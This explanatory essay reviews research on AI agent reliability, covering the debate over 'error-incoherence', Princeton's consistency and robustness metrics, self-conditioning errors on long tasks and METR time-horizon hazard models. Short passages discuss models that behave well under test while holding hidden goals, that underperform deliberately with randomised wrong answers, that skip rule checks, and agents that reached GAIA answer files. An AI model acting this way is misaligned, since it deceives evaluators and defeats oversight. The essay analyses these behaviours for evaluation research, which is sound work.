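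RobertM originally wrote that consistency improved with model size in almost every experiment, but softened the claim after David Johnston, another forum user, pointed out that the results were more mixed. Sonnet 4 was more consistent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others. On one set of safety questions, the larger Claude Opus 4 was less consistent than Sonnet 4.

One of the researchers replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the three kinds of evidence about size. The survey and the artificial optimiser experiment both link greater intelligence to greater incoherence, while the language model results are mixed. But the survey records opinions on which the raters disagreed, and the optimiser experiment used tiny networks and a different kind of variance. The language model results are the most relevant, and in them the direction of the relationship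 depends on how difficult the questions are. The current version of Hägele and colleagues' blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which is a fair summary.

The same researcher gave a more careful argument for expecting incoherent failures. Greater capability doesn't consistently reduce error-incoherence on a fixed task, but error-incoherence is consistently higher on longer tasks. Developers will give more capable models longer tasks, so the failures people see should become more random. The premises have some support, but the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A task that takes today's model hours of trial and error may be short and routine for its successor, whose errors would then depend on which tasks are still long for it.

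### What the label suggests

Much of the dispute concerned the word "incoherence", which the first version of the study used without qualification. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. RobertM argues that the study switched between this meaning and its own technical one. He gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its incoherence score is close to 1, yet it almost never makes a mistake and could be very good at pursuing a harmful goal.

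One of the researchers answered that such a model would still be in a better position than one whose errors were mostly bias. If it pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, the researcher argued, that goal would vary between runs and perhaps within them, making sustained harm less likely. The definition implies variation between runs but not within a run. An agent could pick one of five bad goals at the start of each run and pursue it efficiently to the end. Its errors would be scattered across runs, but it would be fully coherent within each one. Johnston thinks such an agent would be unstable, since whatever made it lose its goal between runs would probably also do so during a run. That is plausible for a long job divided into many sessions, but less so for a short one in which the goal remains in the model's written reasoning.

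Another commenter points out that randomness is sometimes the best policy. A good player of rock, paper, scissors is unpredictable on purpose, and a novelist may want a model that suggests something different each time. How much this counts against the measure depends on what the evaluator scores. In the SWE-bench experiment, two different repairs that pass all the tests count as the same outcome, so variety among good solutions doesn't raise the variance. It would raise the variance if the evaluator compared the agent's individual edits with one approved list.

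In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. They noted that people also use "coherence" to mean making few errors, or making errors that resemble one another within a single run. A later forum post, *From drift to hot mess failures*, applies the narrower cross-sample meaning to unreliable behaviour in long tasks that involve tools.

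The researchers then revised the paper and the blog post. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* has "error incoherence". In the blog post, they changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and described the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures rather than "evidence". One of the researchers apologised for the original post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper.

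The revision is incomplete. The paper's abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent than smaller models" in several settings, without the qualifier. The summary at the top of the blog post still contrasts incoherence with "systematic misalignment", as if a consistent error had to come from a wrong goal. The paper also keeps the argument that systems that optimise one fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. RobertM had dismissed this argument as vacuous, quoting Claude Opus 4.5's answer that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, which language models obviously do. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said that it was the point, because developers have to work for every useful property. If read that way, the argument gives no reason to think that reliable pursuit of a goal is harder to train than anything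 else.

### Ability and aim on both sides of the split

A wrong aim can produce both consistent and random errors, and so can a lack of skill, as the bug-repairing agent shows. Whether an AI system's errors are consistent or random therefore doesn't neatly separate capability from goals.

| | Same failure on every run | Different failures on different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Doesn't know that a library function has changed, so always calls it the old way | Can't locate the fault, so guesses among several likely places |
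| Something wrong with the aim | Always silences the error message | Tries to repair the bug on some runs and tidies the file on others |

Both agents in the left-hand column have an error-incoherence of 0, and the two numbers used to calculate that score are also the same for both.

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. This separates some of the developers' mistakes from the model's. For example, if the developers rewarded the agent whenever the error message disappeared, its habit of silencing messages belongs to the second gap. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, so the bias they measured comes from the first. But the first gap can arise either because an agent can't do what its training rewarded or because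 it is aiming at something else.

Deliberate deception also makes it harder to tell systematic errors from random ones. RobertM complains that the study assumes away systems that behave well during tests to pursue another goal later. One of the researchers replied that such a system fits the framework easily, because consistently bringing about an outcome nobody wants counts as bias. That is true of the runs in which the system acts on its hidden goal. During the tests, however, it would give the answers its evaluators hoped for, and its only visible errors might be ordinary slips that count as variance. A system that underperforms on purpose could also choose its wrong answers at random, which would make its deliberate failures look like confusion.

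The right-hand column is also mixed. A third critic on LessWrong argues that the study pools at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an important instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, never get the information it needs because it didn't look or ask, or have everything it needs and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the critic proposes taking the failed runs, repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information, and seeing which failures remain. The critic hasn't run the experiment, but expects lost instructions to explain most of the random errors on long tasks and few failures to remain after both changes.

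These interventions would reveal more about causes than the ratio does, but they don't quite separate ability from aim. Losing track of an instruction is both a limit of memory, which is an ability, and a failure of persistence. An agent that doesn't ask for information may not care about the result, or may not realise that anything is missing.

The same approach works better on consistent errors, where the evaluator can see what the agent does every time and guess what it might be missing. For the agent that calls a library function the old way, the evaluator could add a sentence explaining the change and run the task another thirty times. If the repairs now succeed, the agent lacked a fact. An agent that silences error messages may also not know, for example, that the message reports a real fault, so the evaluator should explain that too. If it still silences the message in all thirty runs,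 but can repair the same fault when asked to do only that, a wrong aim becomes the more likely explanation.

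## Reliability over repeated runs

Someone who uses the bug-repairing agent needs to know whether it will behave the same way from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate doesn't measure this. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks may fail on the same 40% in every run, in which case people can take over those tasks, or it may fail on a different 40% each time.

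Their team at Princeton University borrowed four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable system behaves the same way each time (consistency), keeps working when conditions change a little (robustness), predicts when it is likely to fail (predictability) and does limited damage when it fails (safety). They describe all four as independent of raw capability. If so, greater capability can't explain a rise in scores on them.

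### Twelve measures and one overall score

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer requests and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats and with simulated tool faults.

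| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent's five runs of a task end the same way. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of them, its score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all five runs agree and would be 0 for an even split.

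Two further measures compare the types of action the agent takes and their order. Suppose the bug-repairing agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, but on the next run it tests before editing. Both runs contain the same types of action in the same proportions, so they score 1 for types. But two of the three steps differ, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, both measures compare only successful runs, since failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons.

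Each robustness measure is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a cap of 1. For predictability, the agent rates its confidence after each task. The Brier score is then

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

To measure safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of the violations. An agent that breaks a rule on 10% of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95.

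Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The average excludes safety so that a high score can't hide a rare disaster. Only the Brier score counts towards predictability, so the overall figure depends on eight of the twelve measures. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, calls the equal weights arbitrary because a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures but keeps them separate and recommends setting minimum results before testing.

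### Slow gains over 24 months

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior is easier on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracy and reliability for each agent. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0% of its tasks and scored 0.85 for reliability, while the least accurate succeeded on 16.7% and scored 0.69. The most accurate agent's success rate was thus nearly five times that of the least accurate, but its reliability score was less than 25% higher.

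Part of that contrast comes from the scale, because an agent that fails at most tasks still scores 0.69 for reliability. Comparing how far each score is from perfect is fairer. Between the same two agents, the failure rate drops by about three quarters, from 83.3% to 20.0%, and the shortfall in reliability drops by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still improves less, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

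The preprint covered 14 models. The team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 for the final version and found the same pattern. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, mostly because its consistency was 0.61 on the first and 0.84 on the second.

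The team also found that agents could access GAIA's answers in a file that came with the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They closed these loopholes and corrected the formula for outcome consistency, so scores from the preprint and the final version aren't directly comparable.

### Constant failure and outcome consistency

Overall reliability lags behind accuracy, but the tracker's scores show a correlation of about 0.92 between the two. Predictability correlates most closely with accuracy (0.93), followed by consistency (0.54) and robustness (0.31). With only 15 agents, the robustness correlation could easily be due to chance. More capable agents might be more reliable for reasons unrelated to the scoring formulas, but the formulas alone would produce much of this pattern.

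Rabanser and colleagues meant outcome consistency to be free of accuracy. Their original formula divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at the agent's success rate. But when a run can only pass or fail, a success rate of p fixes the variance at p(1 − p), so the division leaves nothing to measure. Through a quirk in how the preprint estimated variance, every task with mixed results scored 0. After four readers pointed out the mistake, the team adopted the present formula,

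(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p),

which divides by the largest variance possible at any success rate. This makes the score for each task depend on p alone.

| Success rate on the task | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that goes from never repairing a bug to repairing it half of the time has gained some ability, and its consistency on that bug drops from 1 to 0. From then on, every further gain raises the score. (Error-incoherence, by contrast, rises with the success rate all the way.)

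Across many tasks, accuracy is a weaker guide to reliability, because the same average can come from different mixtures of per-task success rates. The table gives long-run scores for some hypothetical bug-repairing agents. The last column shows the share of bugs that each agent would repair in all five runs.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Repaired in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
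| Never repairs anything | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Always repairs the same 60 bugs out of 100 | 60% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Repairs every bug on 60% of runs | 60% | 0.04 | 8% |
| Always repairs 40, repairs 40 half the time, never repairs 20 | 60% | 0.60 | 41% |
| The same, after learning to repair the last 20 half the time | 70% | 0.40 | 42% |

The three agents with 60% accuracy have very different outcome consistency scores, so the measure captures something that accuracy doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfect agent is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. This justifies using the measure to compare equally accurate agents. When accuracy has also changed, as in the last two rows, a change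 in consistency is much harder to interpret.

Accuracy also limits how low outcome consistency can go. An agent with an average success rate of A can't have an average outcome consistency below (2A − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.44 at 16.7%. In the tracker, the four agents with the highest outcome consistency are also the four most accurate, but the least accurate agent ranks fifth, with 0.80. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, succeeds 50.3% of the time.

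A fault in the test can also raise the score. Every GAIA task with an Excel spreadsheet failed until the team fixed a missing software component, and a task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Using only five runs also inflates the score a little. An agent that succeeds by coin toss should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five tosses can't split evenly.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids rewarding failure by defining reliability as success on every repeated run, as in the last column of the table. An agent that never repairs anything then scores 0. However, this measure is not designed to be independent of ability, so a low score may mean either that the agent is erratic or that it can't do the tasks.

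### Confidence, accuracy and the capped ratio

The Brier score depends on accuracy in a less obvious way. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task. It scores 0.99 for each success and 0.19 for each failure, so its average rises as it succeeds more often. Its *calibration*, which measures how closely its confidence matches its success rate, also improves until its success rate reaches 90%. Only its *discrimination* stays the same. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

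| | Always 90% confident, 30% accurate | Always 90% confident, 80% accurate | Tracker agent, 27.9% accurate | Tracker agent, 80.0% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The two real agents look much like the invented ones. The better agent scores much higher on calibration and predictability, but it is barely better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

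Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and they suspect that developers have trained for it. That may be so, especially for the Claude models, which had the best calibration and included one, Opus 4.7, that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. But rising accuracy alone would improve an overconfident model's calibration. Discrimination, which doesn't automatically improve with accuracy, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. PREreview's reviewer adds that wording can affect the confidence a model reports. Rabanser and colleagues answer that most users have no other way to get a confidence estimate, since developers don't give them access to the model's internal activity.

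Of the three measures, robustness is the closest to being independent of ability. It is the ratio of accuracy with disturbances to accuracy without them, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% gets the same 0.9 as one that drops from 20% to 18%. This removes the overall level of success, but the score still partly reflects ability. A model that is better at understanding hasty messages full of typing errors will score higher even if it pursues its task no differently. The ratio also depends on which tasks each agent can do without disturbances. A weak agent succeeds mainly on easy tasks, where a small disturbance may do little harm, while a stronger one has more borderline successes to lose.

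The cap can hide improvements. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A published rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. Such help could offset harm from other rewordings, and if an agent did better overall on the reworded questions, its capped ratio would still be 1. The cap can also make chance variation look like a loss. If accuracy happens to be a tenth higher in one test and a tenth lower in another, the two capped ratios average 0.95, even if what was changed in each test had no effect on the agent.

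Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, so later models have little room to improve on these measures. Models differed more when instructions were reworded, particularly on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

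Constant failure is another possible reason for high consistency. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, whose results apparently predate the corrected formula, the three most consistent agents succeeded only 34.7%, 20.0% and 28.1% of the time. But failure can't be the whole explanation, because those three also scored highest for order of actions, a measure that leaves out failed runs. They scored 0.65 to 0.73, compared with 0.49 to 0.60 for the other nine. Their few successes may have been on short, easy questions with less room for variation. Comparing the agents only on questions that all of them can answer would help to settle this.

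Results across GAIA's three difficulty levels also fit the formula. As questions got harder, consistency usually rose or fell steadily, depending on the model, whereas Rabanser and colleagues had thought it might be lowest at medium difficulty. One would expect this pattern if harder questions lower a strong model's success rate from nearly 100% towards 50%, and a weak model's from around 50% towards zero.

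The study's best-known finding about behaviour is that agents choose similar types of action on each run but vary the order, which Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when" and attribute to unstable planning. In the tracker, scores for types of action run from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for order from 0.58 to 0.78. Some gap is almost inevitable, because two runs can contain the same actions in different orders but can't follow the same sequence without containing the same actions. The two scores also use different measures of distance, so the gap's size is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for the same actions in shuffled order.

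Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than models that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. They showed no significant advantage in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench. The comparison may slightly understate their reliability, because they probably ran with more randomness. Rabanser and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and changing server load. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their developers' defaults.

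### Different routes to the same result

Most of the twelve measures have little to do with pursuing a goal. The confidence measures test what an agent knows about its own performance. The safety measures test whether it keeps to rules, and an agent that pursues its goal with more determination could score worse on them. For example, an airline agent that is keen to finish a booking change may skip the identity check. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

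Outcome consistency comes closer, but it records only whether a run succeeded. An agent that always silences the error message and one that fails in a different way each time both score 1, because neither ever fixes the bug. The measures of action types and order, which might have distinguished the two agents, exclude failed runs.

On successful runs, those two measures penalise varying routes to the goal, which may be a sign of good pursuit. In the theories that Tugby discusses, a goal-directed system reaches the same outcome in different ways and compensates for disturbances. The most accurate agent in the tracker has the second-highest outcome consistency, 0.85, but the second-lowest score for order, 0.63. It dependably gets the right result, but its varying routes lower its reliability score. Someone auditing an agent that handles customer orders might reasonably object to variation,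 since charging a customer before checking the stock causes trouble if the agent stops halfway, but that is a concern about side effects. Rabanser and colleagues accept that flexibility can be valuable, and suggest that users who want it leave these measures out of the overall score.

Resource consistency has a similar ambiguity. It falls when an agent's cost, time or number of actions varies between runs of the same task. An agent that makes a full effort on one run and little on the next will score low, but so will one that meets an obstacle on the second run and works harder to get past it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, predicts that agents with consistent actions will also use consistent resources. In the tracker, the scores for order and for resources have a correlation of about 0.74, which supports both this prediction and the PREreview reviewer's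 suspicion that the overall score may count the same property more than once.

The test with tool faults requires little persistence, because agents rarely see a fault. It should have revealed the most about persistence, since an agent that cares about the result should respond to a fault by trying again or finding another way. The published code makes one call in five fail, but then retries the call automatically up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would see no faults in about four runs out of five. This may be why so many agents score close to 1.

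A more demanding version would pass every fault on to the agent, permanently disable its usual tool on some runs, and record what it tries before giving up. Taking different routes would then count in the agent's favour if they led to the same result. The experimenter would first have to check that the agent can use the alternative tools when asked, because an agent that doesn't know how to use them will also stop early.

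## Success on long tasks

An agent may complete longer tasks than its predecessor because it is more persistent or because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the early bug-repairing agent rarely gets through a job of more than 70 steps, while the later version often gets through 700. The early version may fail because it gives up, but even an agent that never quits can fail at long jobs, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

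### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the job. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length H that it completes at a success rate of s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half of the time | Chance of completing 300 steps |
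|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 69 steps | 5% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 74% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 97% |

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the task length H that an agent completes 50% of the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles H. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to the agent's score on a single-step test, but it would increase H tenfold. H can therefore grow this much with no change in how the agent pursues its goal.

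The same growth could also come entirely from persistence. Suppose the early agent makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and abandons the job on another 0.9%. It gets past each step with probability 0.999 × 0.991, or about 0.99, and completes 69 steps half of the time. If the later version never abandons a job, it completes 693 steps half of the time, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate.

Recovering from mistakes has a similar effect. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and undoes nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective accuracy of 99.9%. Better recovery could come from a gain in skill, in how the agent pursues its goal, or in both. An evaluator can't tell which of these changes occurred from the rise in length from 69 to 693 alone, and has to look at individual steps.

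### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning (deciding which steps to take), knowledge (knowing how to do them) and execution (carrying them out). The paper tests execution alone, using a task that supplies the plan and the knowledge and in which every step is easy to check.

The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn it receives one or more of the words and must add their values to a running total. For example, if "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after those two words is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39.

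Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models got one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would be getting no more than about 95.5% of steps right. At 99% accuracy, the share of runs without a mistake would not fall below half until turn 69.

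Within both families, larger models kept going for significantly more turns. Larger models usually know more and plan better, but neither advantage helped much here. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up a word or add two numbers, so the individual operations weren't the obstacle. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the values. As in the questions that mixed common sense with arithmetic, combining easy steps was harder than doing them separately.

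Reasoning greatly increased the length. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words models could add up in a single turn while being correct at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words without reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. The table gives the results for four leading models of mid-2025. The last column gives the accuracy per step that would produce each result, calculated from the formula above with s = 0.8.

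| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5 got 18 times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would be enough to explain this. Differences in effort may also have contributed, because adding 2,176 numbers takes a lot of writing. A model that stopped partway and guessed the total would score badly even if it could add well.

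### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If turns were independent and equally easy, a model would be as accurate on turn 100 as on turn 1. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments with one word per turn, accuracy fell as the runs went on. They checked only whether each turn changed the previous total by the right amount, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

Models might do worse later in a long task because the growing text makes the task harder, or because they react to their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with prewritten ones and varied how many were wrong. If a model does worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 after a history with no errors, the decline is due to the length of the text, and any further decline after a history with errors is due to the errors.

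Both effects appeared, but the effect of length shrank as models got larger. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next token, since another wrong total is a likely continuation of a record full of wrong totals.

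The independent-step model can't explain this finding. Letting p fall from turn to turn could account for the effect of length, but not for self-conditioning, in which mistakes on the first 50 turns make a mistake on turn 51 more likely.

Self-conditioning also seems to be more than a lack of skill at the individual steps. On turn 100 the model has the same dictionary and instructions as before, and it does the sum correctly more often after an error-free history than after one with errors. Because the errors change what the model tends to do, self-conditioning looks like a propensity and a weakness in persistence. One could still call it a missing ability, because ignoring a misleading record is also a skill.

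Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text, which would be a gain in how they pursue the goal. Or the models may have benefited from starting afresh on each turn, because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the text.

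Some evidence supports the second reason. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, although the model hadn't changed. This fix works only on tasks where the older turns don't matter. However, prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, which they had not been trained to do in the same way, didn't remove self-conditioning, but that test kept the earlier reasoning in the text, so it doesn't settle the question.

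Telling models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checking used up its context window, and accuracy then fell sharply. The instruction made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors while checking.

Adding up word values is an artificial task, and a run counts as a failure after one mistake even if the model later corrects it. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. In one WebShop run, the agent persisted in a mistake, repeatedly rewording its search and paging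 through irrelevant results.

### Tasks measured in human time

Real jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is likely to succeed on half of its attempts. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

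For most tasks, METR hires professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%. The original suite had 170 tasks. METR (2026) later moved to a larger one, called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228.

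A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and can often write a program in one attempt. An agent whose horizon rises from one hour to five may have learned to write in one attempt programs that it used to build up by trial and error, which would require less persistence.

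METR's longer tasks can also demand more knowledge and better planning, as well as more steps. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a running total of word values would probably not count as a long task either, since it is easy to split up. The time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

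### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's results. In survival analysis, the *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that one hasn't failed yet. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample loses half of its atoms in each half-life:

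S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where the half-life T is also the 50% time horizon. This is the independent-step model with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under the model, any agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The table adds later AI models on the original task suite. A forum user, tdko, reported the figures for o3 and GPT-5.

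| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than a constant-hazard agent with the same 50% horizon.

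One explanation is that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent that survives the early part, where it might misunderstand the job or choose a bad approach, would then be fairly safe. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted this view because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ),

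in which a κ of 1 corresponds to a constant hazard and a lower κ to a falling one. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

Hamilton also found that κ had changed little as models improved. Almost all the progress came from changes in λ, which lower the hazard by the same proportion throughout a task. This would be expected if newer models made fewer mistakes, but a lower chance of quitting at every stage would produce the same pattern. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to the human value, because of the wide gap between its two horizons, but the estimate was similar to those for other models. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the horizons, whereas the observed ratio was 0.09. He suspects that there is too little data on any one model to explain the difference.

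### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A low ratio doesn't require the hazard to fall during any task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but some tasks suit it better than others. On 60% of tasks its half-life is 18 hours, and on the other 40% it is 30 minutes. Its overall success rate is

S(t) = 0.6 · 2^(−t/18) + 0.4 · 2^(−t/0.5),

with t in hours. This curve passes through 80% at 28 minutes and through 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the two horizons of Claude Opus 4.5. The agent soon starts failing the hard tasks, which brings the 80% horizon down. By the time tasks take several hours, nearly all of its successes are on the easy ones, and its success rate on those falls slowly. The hazard appears to decline because the hard tasks have dropped out.

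Tasks of similar length do vary this much in difficulty. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only one task in 32.

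Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) made it exact. Whenever the ratio on METR's type of curve is 1/4 or less, three different mixtures of tasks can each produce the whole curve: one in which the hazard stays constant during each task, one in which it falls, and one in which it rises. More tasks or better measurements wouldn't distinguish the three cases, because their curves are identical.

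Evaluators therefore can't conclude from a falling ratio that newer agents work more steadily once they have started a task. The ratio might also fall because developers have improved their models more on some kinds of task than on others.

### Comparing one run with two

Zhao proposes using repeated runs to find out how the hazard changes during a task. If an agent's hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of the long task than in a second run of the short one, so the long task is easier than the two short runs. If the hazard rises, the long task is harder.

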